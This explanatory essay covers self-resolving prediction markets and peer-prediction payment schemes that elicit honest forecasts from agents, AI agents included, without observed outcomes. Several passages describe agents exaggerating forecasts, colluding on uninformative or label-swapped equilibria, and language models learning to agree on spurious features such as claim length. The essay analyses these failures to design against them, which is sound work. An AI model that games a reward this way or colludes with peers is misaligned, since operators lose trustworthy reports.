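A contract that pays its own closing price gives traders no reason to care whether the claim is true, but Michael Abramowicz, an American law professor, proposed markets of roughly this kind in his 2007 book *Predictocracy*. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson quotes him as wanting governments to base decisions on a market's forecast of whether people will later approve of them. In Abramowicz's "deliberative" markets, later prices determine what earlier trades are worth, so traders have to persuade one another in order to profit.

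A critic on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that this gives traders a strong incentive to manipulate the later markets. Hanson complained in *Deliberation in Prediction Markets* that the book's designs rested on intuition rather than models, experiments or field trials. Abramowicz replied that he had already worked out the mathematics of the deliberative design.

Peter McCluskey also criticised the book in the Bayesian Investor Blog's *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008). He thought Abramowicz underestimated how hard it is to write unambiguous claims, and how easily an agency could word them to its own advantage. His *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), on the same blog, raises a more basic objection. Suppose the company that makes model A buys contracts on "model A is better" until they cost 90 cents. In an ordinary market, anyone who knows the claim is false can sell at 90 cents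 and wait for the outcome. If the closing price settles the bets, waiting doesn't help, because the company wins as long as it can hold the price up until the close. McCluskey expects that manipulators could sometimes set the price wherever they liked.

### Paying agents by the last forecast

The market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed also settles on something the agents themselves produce, but it changes who produces it and who earns money from it. It works as follows:

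1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds its own evidence, and publishes one probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, α.
3. When the market closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The agent who made it is the reference agent.
4. The last k agents, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee. Every other agent earns money according to how much its forecast improved on the one before it, as judged by the last forecast.

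If an agent moves the forecast from q₀ to q, and the last forecast is r, the agent earns

b × [r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule, with the two results weighted by r and 1 − r. The amount r × ln(q) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q) is the negative cross-entropy between the two forecasts, and for any fixed r it is highest when q equals r.

If b is 100 and an agent moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, it earns $38.7 when the last forecast is 0.94 and loses $83.3 when the last forecast is 0.06. The operator can run the same scheme with contracts and the usual automated market maker. The agent would buy 138.6 contracts for $91.6, as before, but with a last forecast of 0.94, each contract would pay 94 cents instead of $1.

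The last agent can't profit by pushing the forecast to an extreme, because it gets a flat fee whatever it forecasts. The flat fee alone would give it no reason to be careful, but the closing time is random, so it doesn't know it is last. Suppose k is 20 and the operator wants about 100 scored agents on average, so it sets α to 1/120. Each agent then has an 85% chance of being followed by at least twenty others, in which case its forecast affects its pay.

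### Why a later forecast can stand in for the truth

Take the running example, in which each agent's test of models A and B is right 80% of the time and the common prior is 0.5. The first agent gets a favourable result, believes the claim with probability 0.8, and says so. The next agent infers the favourable result from this forecast and adds its own. It will get another favourable result with probability 0.68 and forecast 0.941, or an unfavourable one with probability 0.32 and forecast 0.5. The first agent therefore expects the next forecast to be

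0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8.

This is exactly what the first agent believes. If an agent has reported honestly and later agents believe it, it expects the forecast to stay the same on average, however many more tests are run. With enough tests, the last forecast will almost certainly be close to 0 or 1, and the first agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it will be close to 1. So paying agents according to the last forecast is nearly the same as paying them according to the truth.

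The result depends on the later agent seeing the report. When an agent predicts the belief of another agent who hasn't seen its evidence, its best prediction is 0.608, because that agent starts again from the prior. Srinivasan and colleagues also consider running two separate markets on the same claim, each settled by a forecast from the other. This would give agents an incentive to shift their forecasts towards the prior. The incentive also weakens as the other market gathers evidence, but each market would reflect only half the evidence, so the researchers prefer a single market.

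### Why agents might exaggerate

A report that later agents can see is also a report that can mislead them. Suppose that some agents are known to run bigger tests, so a forecast of 0.95 is credible. An agent that really believes 0.8 could then report 0.95. If only one agent follows and trusts the report, it will forecast 0.987 after a favourable test and 0.826 after an unfavourable one. The first agent expects 0.936 on average. Leaving out the constants, its expected log score is

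0.936 × ln(0.95) + 0.064 × ln(0.05) = −0.241,

compared with 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.500 for honesty. Exaggerating has moved the yardstick towards the agent's own forecast. It also makes the yardstick more certain, and a confident forecast that roughly agrees with a confident yardstick scores better than an unsure forecast that matches an unsure one.

The temptation to misreport can be much greater. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, an agent believes a claim with probability 0.49, but a different signal would have led it to a probability of 0.99. Only one agent follows, and its evidence is so weak that it changes the odds by 1%. The first agent scores −0.693 if it reports honestly and −0.055 if it claims 0.99.

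More evidence removes the temptation. The expected score for honesty stays the same however many agents follow, while the expected score for exaggerating falls:

| Later independent tests | Expected score for reporting 0.8 | Expected score for reporting 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.241 |
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.390 |
| 5 | −0.500 | −0.489 |
| 6 | −0.500 | −0.521 |
| 10 | −0.500 | −0.596 |

From the sixth test on, the agent does better by telling the truth. Smaller lies are harder to deter because the agent loses less when the evidence contradicts them. If a report of 0.85 were also credible, it would still be slightly profitable after eight later tests and would stop being profitable only at the ninth.

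The design therefore replaces an observed outcome with fresh evidence about the claim. This evidence keeps an agent honest if the agent hasn't seen it, can't influence it, and expects it to point towards the truth.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

Srinivasan and colleagues make five assumptions about the agents, each of whom has a finite number of possible signals and forecasts once:

- All agents are rational and care only about their expected payment, and this is common knowledge.
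- They share a prior over the claim and everyone's signals, and this is also common knowledge.
- An agent's different possible signals lead to different beliefs, so others can work out its signal from an honest forecast.
- Signals are independent of one another given the truth.
- No agent's signal is arbitrarily weak, and none is arbitrarily strong.

The fourth assumption rules out the claim that exactly one of two servers contains malware. If that claim is true, an infected first server means a clean second one, so the two inspections aren't independent. The fifth assumption requires every possible signal to have a probability of at least η whether the claim is true or false. It also uses δ to measure how much the signals' probabilities differ between those two cases. The calculation multiplies each signal's probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, takes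 the square root, and adds up the results for all possible signals. The total must be at most 1 − δ. For an 80% accurate test, the total is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so δ is 0.2, and η is also 0.2.

The proof starts with a limit on how far an agent's expectation of the last forecast can differ from its own belief. If the reference agent has k signals that the agent hasn't seen, the difference is at most

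¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k.

In the running example this is about 0.94 × 0.8^k, which is 0.10 for ten signals and 0.011 for twenty.

The main result has two versions, depending on whether the operator knows how similar an agent's possible signals can be. If it does, it can choose k large enough that honest forecasting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that if all the other agents forecast honestly and believe earlier forecasts, any agent that does otherwise expects to earn less. If it doesn't, it can choose a small amount ε and find a k for which honest forecasting is an approximate equilibrium, where no scored agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying. Since an agent is scored only with probability (1 − α)^k, its expected gain from lying is at most (1 − α)^k × ε. In both versions, later agents believe any forecast that some possible signal could have produced,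 but may ignore an impossible one.

For the strict version, the formula gives k = 6 in the running example, but k depends heavily on the agents with the least accurate tests. If some agents' tests were right only 55% of the time and others' 80% of the time, the formula would require about a thousand later signals to guarantee the honesty of the agents with weak tests. This number is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest that would work, so fewer signals might be enough in practice. An operator that wanted the guarantee, though, would need a great deal of independent evidence.

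### When the agents agree to ignore the evidence

Honesty is one of several stable patterns. Suppose every agent repeats the opening forecast of 0.5 and expects the others to do the same. An agent with a favourable test would lose money by reporting 0.8, because the last forecast would still be 0.5. This is an uninformative equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate it, but their payment rule makes it unattractive. Agents earn nothing for repeating the previous forecast because they haven't improved it, whereas agents with evidence expect to earn something in the honest equilibrium.

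The exception is the first agent. If all agents settle on 0.99, the first one moves the forecast there from 0.5 and earns $63.7, whereas an honest forecast would have earned it an expected $19.3. It can't do this alone, but a developer that controlled all the agents could have the first one announce near-certainty and the rest repeat it. The developer would then collect almost the whole subsidy on every claim without running any tests. In a market with an observed outcome, the same strategy would lose heavily whenever the announced answer was wrong.

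Agents could also all swap "true" and "false". They would be paid the same as for honesty, but a claim they thought 90% likely to be true would be priced at 10%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this a theoretical curiosity, since the agents would have to coordinate on it.

The operator could pay agents without waiting for the market to close by scoring each one against a reference agent, the one k places later, but this scheme has a worse flaw. If k is even, agents can alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each agent then completely contradicts the one before it and matches its reference agent, so each agent's payment under the formula is infinite. Using one fixed reference agent for everyone prevents this and limits the operator's losses.

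### Manipulators with something else to gain

The theorem covers only agents that care about nothing but what the market pays them. The maker of model A might accept losses on its forecasts if the final price brought it customers. McCluskey estimates that if M of N traders are pushing the price in one direction, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is M/N. He finds this somewhat concerning but considers it a clear improvement on the earlier design, because attracting many honest traders can make manipulation expensive.

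His estimate leaves out the effect of manipulators on the honest agents. Suppose the claim is false and ten honest agents run tests, eight of which are unfavourable. The ten results put the probability that the claim is true at about 0.0002. Now add six manipulators who report as if their tests were favourable. The chance that one of them comes last is 37.5%. But if the honest agents treat every report as honest, as the equilibrium requires, the favourable and unfavourable reports cancel out, and even an honest agent who comes last would forecast 0.5. Agents that suspected manipulation could discount the reports, but they would need to agree on how much.

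The paper offers partial remedies. The operator can average several reference agents' forecasts, which reduces the effect of any one careless or uninformed agent. It can also place k trusted agents at the end of the market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, discuss an earlier scheme of this kind, where a separate market of experts settles the main one. They object that the operator must already know who the experts are, and that an operator who knows this needs a market less. Trusted agents with their own tests would also bring the market closer to having an ordinary judge.

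### When later agents have nothing to add

If later agents have no evidence of their own, they can only repeat what they have read. An agent that reports 0.95 is then scored against a final forecast of 0.95, and its score of −0.199 is even better than it would be with one informed follower. As an extreme case, McCluskey thinks a market would be pointless on how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, where nobody expects later traders to be better informed.

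He sees more promise in questions where evidence accumulates without ever being conclusive. His example is whether a social media site in spring 2020 should have suppressed, as misinformation, the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People have better evidence now, but not enough to settle the question. Paying traders in 2020 based on a forecast made years later would have given them a reason to anticipate what that evidence would show.

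Evidence also has to be worth collecting. In the running example with b = 100, the first agent expects to earn $19.3 from its test. Once the forecast has reached 0.94, the next test is worth $4.5, and at 0.996 it is worth about 30 cents. If a test costs $5, agents stop running tests after two favourable results, but the design relies on later tests to give those first two agents a reason to report honestly. An ordinary market also stops paying for new evidence as it grows confident, but it still pays early traders according to the eventual outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to future work.

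Copies of one model that read the same documents would also add little new evidence, however many of them made forecasts. An agent that knew their shared answer was wrong would lose money by saying so, because the last forecast would repeat the mistake.

Different priors can also make honesty a poor policy. Suppose one agent has a prior of 0.5, sees a favourable test and now gives the claim a probability of 0.8. A second agent, whose prior is 0.8, will make the final forecast after one more test. Even if the second agent correctly infers the first test result, the first agent expects a final forecast of 0.926, so reporting 0.8 isn't its best policy. More tests would reduce this gap, since enough evidence outweighs either prior. But if the agents don't know one another's priors, later agents can't recover the evidence from a forecast of 0.8, because it could reflect either a favourable test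 or no test.

McCluskey thinks the design would modestly improve prediction markets but is still moderately concerned about manipulation. He finds it reasonable to assume honest traders if there is even a very small chance that the truth will eventually settle the bets, and less reasonable if the last forecast is certain to settle them. The theorem doesn't need such a chance, but it would help break up the uninformative equilibrium. If everyone else reports 0.5 and there is a 10% chance that the truth will settle the bets, an agent that believes the probability is 0.8 does best to report 0.53, which differs enough from 0.5 to reveal its signal.

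### Experiments with human traders

Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to run experiments. Two earlier experiments tested a simpler design, in which the market price at a moment unknown to the traders settles the bets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams predicted that people would trade in such a market much as they do in an ordinary one. Each trader wants to bet as the others will, so they need something obvious to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. Traders should therefore develop a convention of taking the question at face value. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compare this with the stock market, where no final event reveals what a share is really worth, but traders still treat good company results as a reason to buy.

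In their experiment, four students at the University of Kent and two professionals in Melbourne traded in markets that were identical except that outside events settled half of them and the markets' own prices settled the other half. The authors report that trading was highly similar in the two halves, but they describe the experiment as a case study too small for statistical inference. They knew of only one previous experiment, which was confidential on national security grounds.

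*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) compared matching pairs of ordinary and self-resolving markets. Price movements were significantly more alike within these pairs than within pairs matched at random, and average accuracy was practically the same in both kinds of market.

These results suggest that prices in such markets can reflect the question, at least at first, but they are weaker evidence about a market that people rely on. Participants in the first experiment read in their information sheet that prices in these markets tend to be good approximations of how likely events are, which may have encouraged them to take the questions at face value. A trader with an outside interest in the price would have a reason to break the convention. Traders might also coordinate on something else obvious, such as an opening price or a well-known benchmark, instead of the question.

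Users of Manifold have also tried self-resolving markets. *Self-resolving*, a guide for people who create markets there, reports that many experiments have shown them to be a bad idea in general, because nothing ties the payout to the question. Results were acceptable in many low-stakes markets whose creators reserved the right to overrule a price that seemed manipulated, though it can be very hard to tell manipulation from betting on one's beliefs. The guide instead recommends settling such markets by a poll, or giving each market some chance of a proper investigation and cancelling the bets otherwise. One creator, asking whether Biden would be president on a certain date in October, combined market settlement with a chance of ordinary settlement and protection against last-minute trades. The guide considers this less robust than a simple poll.

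### Trading in order to publish evidence

In every design so far, agents have to recover evidence from numbers. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) argues that this fails when scientists don't know what kind of evidence their colleagues hold. Suppose a hypothesis and two rival explanations are equally likely. One expert has ruled out the first rival, and another has ruled out the second. Each gives the hypothesis a probability of one half, although together they could prove it. If they exchange only probabilities, the result depends on what they assume about each other's evidence. If they assume they ruled out different rivals, they become certain of the hypothesis. If they assume they ruled out the same one, they stay at one half. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle at 0.69.

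The proposed remedy is a market with a public chat. Each expert starts with the same amount of play money, and trading can't end until the market has been quiet for an announced period. A random draw then decides whether the contracts pay, and the probability that they do equals the final price. The operator can give real rewards in proportion to the play money each expert ends up with. The operator invites the experts to trade as if the truth of the hypothesis would settle the bets, and to post their evidence in the chat once they have entered the market.

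An expert who has ruled out one rival would buy at the current price of 33 cents, then post the data. The other traders would check it and raise the price to 50 cents, giving the expert a profit. Trading without posting the data would earn nothing, because the many traders without private evidence would return the price to 33 cents. The second expert would then also buy and post data, and the price would rise to $1. Readers would see both the price and the reasons for it.

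Osipov and Osipov prove that if the experts all believe that the others will follow the invitation, each does best to follow it too. They also prove that if every piece of evidence works as a direct argument for or against the hypothesis, the market ends either with a public proof or disproof or with all the evidence made public. The proofs assume that experts can verify whatever others post, that false evidence persuades nobody, and that there are enough uninformed traders to hold the price steady. They argue less formally that the design would still work if these assumptions were relaxed somewhat, but they haven't run it.

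One experiment suggests that open evidence helps. Almenberg and colleagues (2009) had people trade on the order in which three genes activate one another. The market failed to pool the traders' evidence in half the cases when it was private, but the price was right every time when all the evidence was public. The language models in Galanis's markets could post messages but mostly kept their evidence to themselves. They couldn't prove what they said, so a trader that bought first and then revealed its evidence couldn't count on the others to believe it.

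The evidence in the chat connects the price to the facts, and that connection is only as strong as the traders' ability to check the evidence. The random draw doesn't help, because a contract pays its own final price on average. If everyone expected everyone else to follow an invitation to trade as if the hypothesis were false, doing so would be as stable as honest trading. Traders may be able to check an experiment with complete data quite thoroughly, but when they read a long argument about which of two models is the better lawyer, they may have little to judge it by except whether it persuades them.

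## Can agents be paid by comparing their answers with one another's?

Srinivasan and colleagues' market needs a long line of agents, each of which reads the earlier forecasts and adds a new test. An operator that has only a few agents, or wants their evidence before they influence one another, could instead question them all privately at the same time and pay each by comparing its answer with another's. Researchers developed such payments for product reviews, image labels and student grading, where checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking.

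Suppose a claim comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, so the agents share a prior of 0.9. Each agent runs its own test of the claim, which is right 80% of the time, and then answers "true" or "false". An honest agent reports its test's result, even if it still believes the opposite. Two agents' tests both support the claim 58% of the time, both contradict it 10% of the time, and disagree 32% of the time.

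### Paying for a match

The simplest scheme pays two agents $1 each if their answers match. An agent whose test went against the claim still believes it with probability 0.692, because the prior outweighs a single test. It therefore expects another agent's test to favour the claim with probability

0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.2 = 0.615.

If the other agent is honest, answering "true" earns 61.5 cents on average and answering "false" earns 38.5. So the agent answers "true", as does every agent with a favourable test, and its answer doesn't reveal its test result.

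Matching works for some claims. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition that, whichever result an agent gets, it must think its peer probably got the same one. With tests that are 80% accurate, this holds for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, which includes the earlier claim about models A and B. It fails when agents already lean strongly one way, which is when an operator would most want to hear about a surprising result.

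The ESP game collected labels for over a hundred million images by showing two players the same picture and giving them points when they typed the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves more generally that, whatever the operator asks, there is an equilibrium in which both agents give the answer that their common knowledge supports, and either would lose by changing its answer alone. In the example, the agents' common knowledge is the prior of 0.9, so both say "true".

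Agents who reason about each other's answers may do even worse. In a version of one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, a claim is false with probability 0.40, true for an obscure reason with probability 0.35, and true for an obvious reason with probability 0.25. One agent can always tell whether the claim is true. The other recognises only the obvious reason, and otherwise thinks the claim is false with probability 0.40/0.75 = 0.53. When the first agent knows that the claim is true, it expects the second to say "false" with probability 0.35/0.60 = 0.58, so it says "false" too. Since the first agent now always says "false", the second does best to say "false" as well, even when the obvious reason applies and both know that the claim is true. Their common knowledge alone made the claim 60% likely to be true.

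No payment rule that only compares agents' answers can guarantee better answers than common knowledge for every possible kind of evidence. Suppose one agent has run a test and the others know nothing beyond the prior. The others' answers can't vary with the test result, so whichever answer earns the first agent most after a favourable result also earns it most after an unfavourable one. The operator therefore can't give it a financial incentive to reveal which result it got. To do better than common knowledge, a scheme has to assume something about how the agents' evidence is related.

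### Paying for the forecast behind an answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, assume that the operator knows the prior and the accuracy of the tests. They call their scheme the peer-prediction method. The agent still says only "true" or "false". The operator works out how an agent with that test result would forecast another agent's answer, and pays the logarithmic score of this forecast. An answer of "true" implies a 0.784 chance that the other agent says "true", and an answer of "false" implies a chance of 0.615. The payments are therefore:

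| Agent's answer | Other agent says "true" | Other agent says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | ln(0.784) = −0.244 | ln(0.216) = −1.531 |
| "False" | ln(0.615) = −0.486 | ln(0.385) = −0.956 |

An agent whose test went against the claim expects a score of −0.666 if it reports that result and −0.739 if it says "true". It believes the other agent will say "true" with probability 0.615, and the operator scores that belief only if the agent answers honestly. The method works with any proper scoring rule, as long as different test results lead to different forecasts of the other agent's answer.

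The operator can add a flat fee to make the payments positive, and multiply them to cover the cost of testing. The multiplier may have to be large, because an agent that skips the test and says "true" expects a score of −0.578, only 0.019 less than an honest agent's average of −0.560. If a test costs $5, the operator has to multiply the scores by about 265 before testing is worthwhile.

If the operator has the wrong prior, the scheme can reward the wrong answer. Suppose the operator assumes a prior of 0.5 when the agents know it is 0.9. The operator then treats "true" as a forecast of 0.68 and "false" as a forecast of 0.32. The agent with an unfavourable test expects a score of −0.676 for saying "true" and −0.849 for saying "false", so it lies, just as it would if the operator paid for matches. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking the agents for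 their priors before they see the evidence. Using past ratings is reasonable for restaurants and films, but a new kind of claim has none.

Agents may also know something about their peers that the operator doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She might change her own answer so that the operator attributes to her a better forecast of theirs. Similarly, an AI agent that knows its peer's habitual mistakes could profit by anticipating them.

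### When everyone gives the same answer

Under the peer-prediction method, no agent gains by lying alone when the others are honest, but the agents can earn more if they all ignore the evidence. If every agent always says "true", each earns −0.244, compared with an average of −0.560 when all are honest, and saves the cost of the tests. An agent that switched to "false" on its own would get −0.486, so it has no reason to switch.

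Waggoner and Chen show that almost every scheme of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium. If the agents ignore their tests, they are playing an ordinary game in which each picks an answer and the payment rule sets the winnings, and such a game has an equilibrium under very weak conditions. The operator can only try to make the uninformative equilibrium less profitable than honesty.

One attempt subtracts the score that an agent would have earned by forecasting from the prior alone, which in the example gives "true" a probability of 0.74. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, point out that this isn't enough. Honesty now earns 0.013 on average, but always saying "true" earns 0.057, because the operator still subtracts the score of a forecast meant for honest agents when no agent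 is being honest.

Miller and colleagues suggest making each agent pay for another agent's score, so that the group can't profit from collusion. Agents who all say "true" would break even. But honest agents would also break even on average before paying for their tests, so they would lose money by testing. The operator could also choose whose answers to compare only after everyone has reported, or look for suspicious patterns and call in an outside expert.

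### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that does not require the operator to know the prior. Each agent gives its answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An agent earns more if its answer is more common than the others predicted.

An agent whose test went against the claim expects 38.5% of the others to say "false". It expects them to predict only 28.1% on average, because most of them probably had favourable tests and so underestimate how many will say "false". It therefore expects its own answer to be more common than the others predict, even though it expects to be in the minority.

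As Kong and Schoenebeck describe the scheme, the payment for an answer is

ln(share of agents who gave that answer) − ln(share that another agent predicted).

In a very large group, the agent with an unfavourable test expects this formula to pay 0.127 if it answers honestly and −0.313 if it says "true". If everyone always says "true", they also predict that everyone will, so the formula pays ln(1) − ln(1) = 0. A separate logarithmic score rewards each agent for its predictions, and the operator gives this score less weight than the payment for the answer.

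Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many agents with the same prior, whose tests are independent given the state of the world. Others have since adapted the scheme to small groups, but Kong and Schoenebeck note that most of this work doesn't analyse the dishonest equilibria.

### Comparing answers across claims

An operator with many similar claims can estimate how often agents would agree by chance. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) studies this setting and assumes the operator can't observe the right answers or how hard anyone worked. Its scheme pays an agent for matching a peer's answer on the same claim, and subtracts a payment if the agent's answer matches the peer's answer to a different claim.

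Suppose each claim has a prior probability of 0.9 of being true. An agent whose test result for one claim is "false" expects its peer to say "false" about the same claim with probability 0.385, and about another claim with probability 0.26. Saying "false" therefore earns 0.385 − 0.26 = 0.125 on average, while saying "true" earns 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125. If everyone always says "true", the agents match on every pair of claims, so the two payments cancel out.

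This version handles only two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, allow more by rewarding pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. Under their scheme, no other pattern of reporting earns more than honesty, and agents who skip the work earn strictly less. The operator can learn which answers go together from the reports, but the guarantee then becomes approximate. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) notes that the main advantage of using many tasks is that the operator doesn't need to know the prior and agents don't need to forecast one another's answers.

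Kong and Schoenebeck explain why this family of schemes works. Their mechanism pays each agent according to the mutual information between its answers and a peer's, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. An agent cannot make its answers more informative about its peer's by distorting or ignoring its test results. With infinitely many similar questions, an agent therefore does best by answering honestly, whatever the others do.

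But the schemes reward any information that agents have in common, even if it is unrelated to the truth. The agents could agree to say "true" whenever a claim contains an even number of words and "false" otherwise. If half the claims do, their answers would match every time on the same claim and half the time on different claims, for an average payment of 0.5. Honest agents would earn only 0.065. The proofs exclude this by assuming that an agent can base its answer only on its test result. Real claims also differ in length, style and topic, and language models rewarded for agreeing might learn in training to base their answers on such a feature, without any deliberate coordination.

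### Betting on other agents' answers

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) turns the comparison into a bet. Each agent answers "true" or "false", and a contract will pay the share of agents who answered "true", so it pays 80 cents if 80% did. The operator then draws a price at random. Agents who answered "true" may buy the contract at that price, and agents who answered "false" may sell it. An agent with a favourable test expects the contract to pay 78.4 cents, and one with an unfavourable test expects 61.5 cents. At a price of 70 cents, the first wants to buy and the second wants to sell.

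The operator takes the other side of every trade. It sells to the "true" group only if most of the "false" group want to sell, and buys from the "false" group only if most of the "true" group want to buy. So if the agents are honest, trades happen only at prices between 61.5 and 78.4 cents. An agent with an unfavourable test could lie to buy, but it would pay more than the 61.5 cents it expects to get back. If everyone gives the same answer, one group is empty and nobody trades.

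Baillon's market can work with as few as four agents, if each bets on the answers of three others and the operator cancels the bet when those three agree. The agents must have roughly the same prior, and each agent's evidence must be one of only two kinds. A mixture of experts and amateurs breaks the second condition, because an expert who answers "true" and an amateur who answers "true" expect different answers from the others. The operator also has to subsidise the market by up to $1 per agent for a $1 contract.

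The market has to run in a single step. If agents could see how many others were buying and selling, they would know what the contract would pay, and there would be nothing left to bet on. The price is random and carries no information about the claim, so the operator has to work out the claim's credibility from the agents' answers.

*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) proposes a related market for agents who must decide whether to pay for evidence. As Peker describes it, the price is the share of "true" answers people would expect in advance, 74 cents in the example. On average, an agent with a favourable test gains 4.4 cents by buying, and one with an unfavourable test gains 12.5 cents by selling. An agent without a test expects the contract to pay exactly its price, so the agent has nothing to gain by trading.

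In one of their two experiments, the market led people to pay for information and reveal it in a simple prediction task. In the other, run online, people in the market were more likely to admit to stigmatised behaviour they could easily have denied. This is encouraging evidence that such bets can work on people, but neither result shows what a group would do given time to organise against the scheme. Unless some further rule prevents it, a group that always bought would pay 74 cents for a contract worth $1.

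In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, Baillon and Xu (2021) let agents bet on how an item's rating will compare with that of a randomly chosen item. Like the payments across many claims, this method compares an answer with other answers.

The table compares the schemes in the example. The operator can rescale any of them, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Scheme | Average payment for honesty | Payment if everyone says "true" | What the scheme needs |
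|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | −0.560 | −0.244 | An operator that knows the prior and the tests' accuracy |
| Bayesian truth serum (payment for answers) | 0.059 | 0 | Many agents with a common prior, and predictions from each |
| Payments across claims | 0.065 | 0 | Many similar claims |
| Bayesian market | 0.014 | 0 | Agents with nearly the same prior and two kinds of evidence |
| Peer prediction market | 0.065 | 0.260 | An operator that knows what share of "true" answers to expect |

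The operator still has to turn honest answers into a probability, and the majority can be a bad guide. Suppose each agent runs a test that gives "true" for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Most agents will then answer "true" whether or not the claim is true. An operator that knows these rates can see that a 60% share of "true" answers points to a false claim. An operator that doesn't know them could ask the agents to predict how others will answer. If the claim is false and the agents start with a prior of 0.5, they will predict on average that 27% of answers will be "false". The actual share will be 40%, so "false" is surprisingly common, which points to a false claim. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) extends Bayesian markets to combining evidence about events that never resolve.

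### Why reports alone can't show which answer means "true"

Suppose all the agents swap their answers, saying "false" when a test favours the claim and "true" when it doesn't. Compare this with a mirrored world in which the prior is 0.1, the tests are still right 80% of the time, and everyone is honest. The probabilities of each pair of answers are:

| Answers of two agents | Prior 0.9, honest | Prior 0.9, swapped | Prior 0.1, honest |
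|---|---|---|---|
| Both "true" | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both "false" | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The last two columns are identical, and would be for any number of agents. An operator that sees only the reports and doesn't know the prior therefore can't tell whether agents are swapping their answers or answering honestly in the mirrored world.

Kong and Schoenebeck use this to prove that any such scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium for every prior also makes swapping an equilibrium. Each agent who swaps has a counterpart in the mirrored world who gives the same answer honestly. Both have the same beliefs about what the other agents will report, so both expect the same payment for any given answer. If honesty is the counterpart's best choice, swapping is therefore the agent's best choice.

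Such a scheme also cannot always pay more for honesty than for swapping labels. Let H be the average payment for honesty in the original world and H′ the average payment for honesty in the mirrored one. Swapping earns H′ in the original world and H in the mirrored one. For honesty to pay more in both worlds, H would have to be greater than H′ and H′ greater than H. At best, a scheme can pay more for honesty than for any other strategy except relabelling, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) proves that its scheme does this.

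Srinivasan and colleagues apply their honesty theorem to the claim's negation to prove that the same swap is an equilibrium in their market. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such relabelling unnatural and risky, and point out that it takes as much effort as honesty. These are fair reasons to doubt that agents would swap deliberately.

A more likely problem is that the agents report honestly but their tests mislead them. Suppose the prior is 0.1 and the tests are right only 20% of the time, perhaps because they all draw on the same popular misconception. Honest answers would then follow exactly the pattern in the table's first column. If most of a large group said "true", the claim would almost certainly be false. Payments based on comparing answers can get agents to report their test results honestly, but they can't show whether the tests are usually right.

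### Breaking the tie

An operator that knows the prior can rule out some of these worlds. If it knows that 90% of such claims are true and that the tests are good, it should expect about 74% of answers to be "true", or 26% if all agents swap their answers. Under the peer-prediction method, agents who all swap earn −0.901 on average, much less than the −0.560 they earn by being honest. Swapping also isn't stable, because an agent with an unfavourable test does better to say "false", like most of the others, than to swap. Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a modified version of the method for yes-or-no questions that uses a known prior to pay honesty more than every other equilibrium, including the one where everyone says "true".

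Knowing the prior doesn't help when it is 0.5 and the tests are equally accurate for true and false claims, as with models A and B. The mirrored world then has the same prior, so honest and swapped answers look identical.

Even then, verified claims can break the tie between honest and swapped answers. Suppose twenty-five agents with tests that are 80% accurate answer a claim, and the operator independently finds out whether it is true. The majority will almost certainly be right if the agents are honest, and wrong if they have all swapped "true" and "false". One verified claim is therefore enough to show which labels they are using, if they use the same labels for every claim and don't know in advance which one the operator will check. A few more would also show whether the tests are misleading, at least for claims like those the operator can verify.

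Miller and colleagues observe that an operator with independent information about a claim could simply pay agents for predicting that information. Peer payments are useful for claims where the operator has no such information, and the operator can supplement them by auditing a sample of claims.

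## What happened when language models were rewarded for agreeing?

Several research groups have rewarded language models for agreeing with one another, or with themselves, instead of for being right. They used questions with known answers but kept the answers out of the reward, then checked whether the models had become more accurate. However, they often still used the answers indirectly, such as to choose which model should act as judge or when to stop training.

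### Peer prediction with a weak judge

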